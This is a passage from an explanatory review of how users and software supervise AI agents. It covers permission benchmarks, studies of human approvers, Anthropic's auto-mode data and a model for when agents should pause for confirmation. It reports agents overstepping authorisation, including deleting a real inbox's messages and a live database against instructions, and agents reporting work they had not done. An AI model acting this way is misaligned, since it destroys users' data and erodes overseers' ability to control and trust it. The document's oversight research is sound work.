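Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Asking may have prevented some unauthorised actions, since the simulated user always refused them. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs (68%) where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it contacted the user only after the unauthorised action.

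### Limits in words and limits in software

A limit stated in words can fail outside a test. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. The harness had apparently dropped the instruction when it compressed the agent's context.

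One of the ordinary pressures in AuthorizationBench is a large volume of material, which can make an agent lose an early detail that defines what it may do. Chu's controlled experiments, described earlier, produced a similar failure when a summary kept an approval but left out its withdrawal. An inbox agent is especially vulnerable because the more messages it reads, the sooner its harness must compress the context that holds the user's instruction.

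In the other incident, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. After that change, an agent working on the development database could still ignore an instruction, but it could no longer reach the live data by doing so.

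These are single cases, so they can't show how often such instructions fail. They do show why it matters where a limit is kept. A summary can drop an instruction, but a rule in the harness or the database still applies at step 500.

However, software can enforce only the limits it can recognise. A harness can easily block every deletion, but it can't easily single out the messages that the user would have wanted to keep. Strict limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Claude Code also has a setting that turns off all permission requests, but Anthropic calls this setting unsafe in most situations.

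Yan tested a way to turn plain-language rules into limits that software enforces. If a user decides that an agent must never spend money, a language model reads each tool's description and decides whether the tool can spend money, and the software blocks every tool the model labels that way. In a simulation with 120 tools and a "never" rule for each kind of action, the system allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The errors came from the labelling, since the software enforced the rules reliably on correctly labelled tools. Yan concludes that the labelling model shouldn't serve as a security boundary on its own.

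### What supervisors let through

A person may have to decide cases that neither the instructions nor the software can settle. In August 2026, Yan tested how well 113 people from outside the software industry do this. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The participant's stated goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a \$25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

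The participants worked under one of three systems:

- In the first group, they approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

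The last row of the table covers only the overreach that the system referred to a participant.

| Measure | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
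| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Even the most successful group failed to block two-fifths of the overreach. The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writing group and the automated-review group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

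The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

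The automated review most clearly suggests that the person was the weak point. The model referred all seven cases of overreach to participants, along with three actions the task required. Participants still approved nearly half of the overreach. Blocking all ten actions would have prevented the overreach, but also the three required actions. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 also didn't help participants choose better.

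Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted any action the task hadn't called for as overreach, and participants may have welcomed some of these actions. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while at most 48% let it post about the trip. Participants may also have been more relaxed because their own money and messages weren't at stake. But they sometimes went against their own stated wishes. Before the day began, participants in the own-rules group said which actions the assistant should never take, and they later approved 24 of the 56 such actions it asked about.

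People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who had blocked the least. Developers therefore won't learn whether their approval system works by asking users if they feel in control.

Professional testers did much worse in a study Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

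The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen at least 50 requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, and participants read a plain description of each. Anthropic's testers saw commands written as code, with one dangerous command among many routine ones. Anthropic's setup is closer to real use, where most requests are harmless and a person who approves without reading is usually right. But its testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

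Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different people and different work.

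### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most requests probably concern safe commands. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands.

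Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The median stretch of independent work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

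Experienced users interrupted the agent more often as well, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance, which gives new users little reason to interrupt, to watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people stepped in before an error did any damage, or how many errors they missed. Not all interruptions were corrections. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, but 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

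The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% and sought approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

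In a separate sample from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people may check least closely the runs where an error has the most opportunities to spread.

Users' complaints suggest that agents fail to ask more often than they ask unnecessarily, but complaints are poor evidence of frequency. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or language models, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected. The agent took a consequential step without asking in 276 of these, asked when it should have gone ahead in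 81, and did work outside the task in another 498.

The ratio of 276 to 81 doesn't show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. People are more likely to post about an agent deleting a folder than about having to click "approve" repeatedly, and heavy users of coding agents wrote a large share of the posts.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users to check for selection bias. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants also rated unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious failures, which would help explain why few people write about them.

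The survey also suggests that supervisors are poorly placed to catch the failures they fear most, since participants expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. The kinds they considered both serious and hard to spot included taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ratings for any single kind are uncertain.

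In response to a failure, participants most often proposed changing the instructions they gave the agent, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. Those who had experienced one preferred new instructions, which depend on the agent following them, or more manual checking, which depends on the user paying attention.

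### The case for fewer, better-placed checks

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that telling people to be more careful won't fix poor supervision, because supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

They argue that a person who receives one routine request after another within a session stops reading them closely. They also argue that, over a longer period, a person who leaves the work to an agent gets less practice at it and so becomes worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this second problem as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes able to do more by itself.

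Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find errors even harder to notice. Supervisors already rely on agents' reports, which, as described earlier, often claim work the agents didn't do.

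This is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The decline that Anthropic saw within sessions fits the claim about fatigue. The claim about lost skills rests mainly on research into older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To test it for agents, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and measure how well they catch planted errors. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, which seems at odds with steady disengagement, although more interruptions don't necessarily mean better judgment. The proposed training loop is a prediction that nobody has yet shown in practice.

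Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can evaluate search results in their own time, while users must authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep track of. The second is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired supervisor may not read them, and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong decision. The third is that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences would pass users' lapses of attention on to the models.

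They propose treating a supervisor's attention as scarce. Developers would specify what an agent may do without approval and reserve approval requests for decisions that need human judgement. Software would check whatever doesn't need a person, and the agent would group related actions so the reviewer could see how they fit together. For important decisions, reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

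Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work, and give a break or retraining to supervisors who miss them. This would measure the quality of supervision directly, unlike a survey about feeling in control. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They haven't tested their proposals together.

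Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of this difference must come from the content, because a user can reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach. A plan is also just another written limit, which the agent may not follow. In 763 of the failures Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent departed from an agreed plan or from the course the user expected.

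Fewer checks help only if they come at the right time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; CHI 2026) calculates when an agent should pause for confirmation. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, participants usually read from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if they had to check every step, it would be easier to do the task themselves.

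The model chooses the checks that minimise the total time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P\,V[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,\bigl(D_m + C_m + R_m + V[m-1]\bigr)$$

Here $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time the check takes, $P$ is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, and $Q_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. If there is an error, the user takes $D_m$ to find it and $C_m$ to explain the correction, and the agent takes $R_m$ to redo the work. $V[k]$ is the shortest expected time to finish once the user knows everything up to step $k$ is right. A program starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best $j$ for every $i$.

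For example, suppose a task has 12 steps that take the agent 10 seconds each, and the agent goes wrong at step 3. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds. If the user also checks after step 6, the agent must redo only four, which takes 40 seconds. But if the agent first goes wrong at step 11, the check after step 6 takes up the user's time without reducing the number of steps to redo.

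Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because there were fewer steps to consider.

Almost all of the time saved came from runs where the agent went wrong early. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% in those runs and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. In the studies of failed runs described earlier, the decisive error usually came early, so an early check may help more than several evenly spaced ones.

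Zhou and colleagues assumed in this calculation that the agent gets between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, which would give it about a one-in-three chance of completing each of these tasks without an error. A more accurate agent would need fewer checks. They also assumed that an agent never corrects its own mistakes, so the calculation overstates the value of early checks for an agent that sometimes does.

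The model's more serious flaw is its assumption that a user who checks will always recognise an error. Even in the small preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In the main test, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. If users caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, each check would take about as long but miss most errors. The best schedule of checks for an attentive user could therefore work poorly when that user is tired.

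The model also accounts only for time, so a wrong payment counts the same as a badly cropped image if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems to be. Despite its move away from manual approval, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
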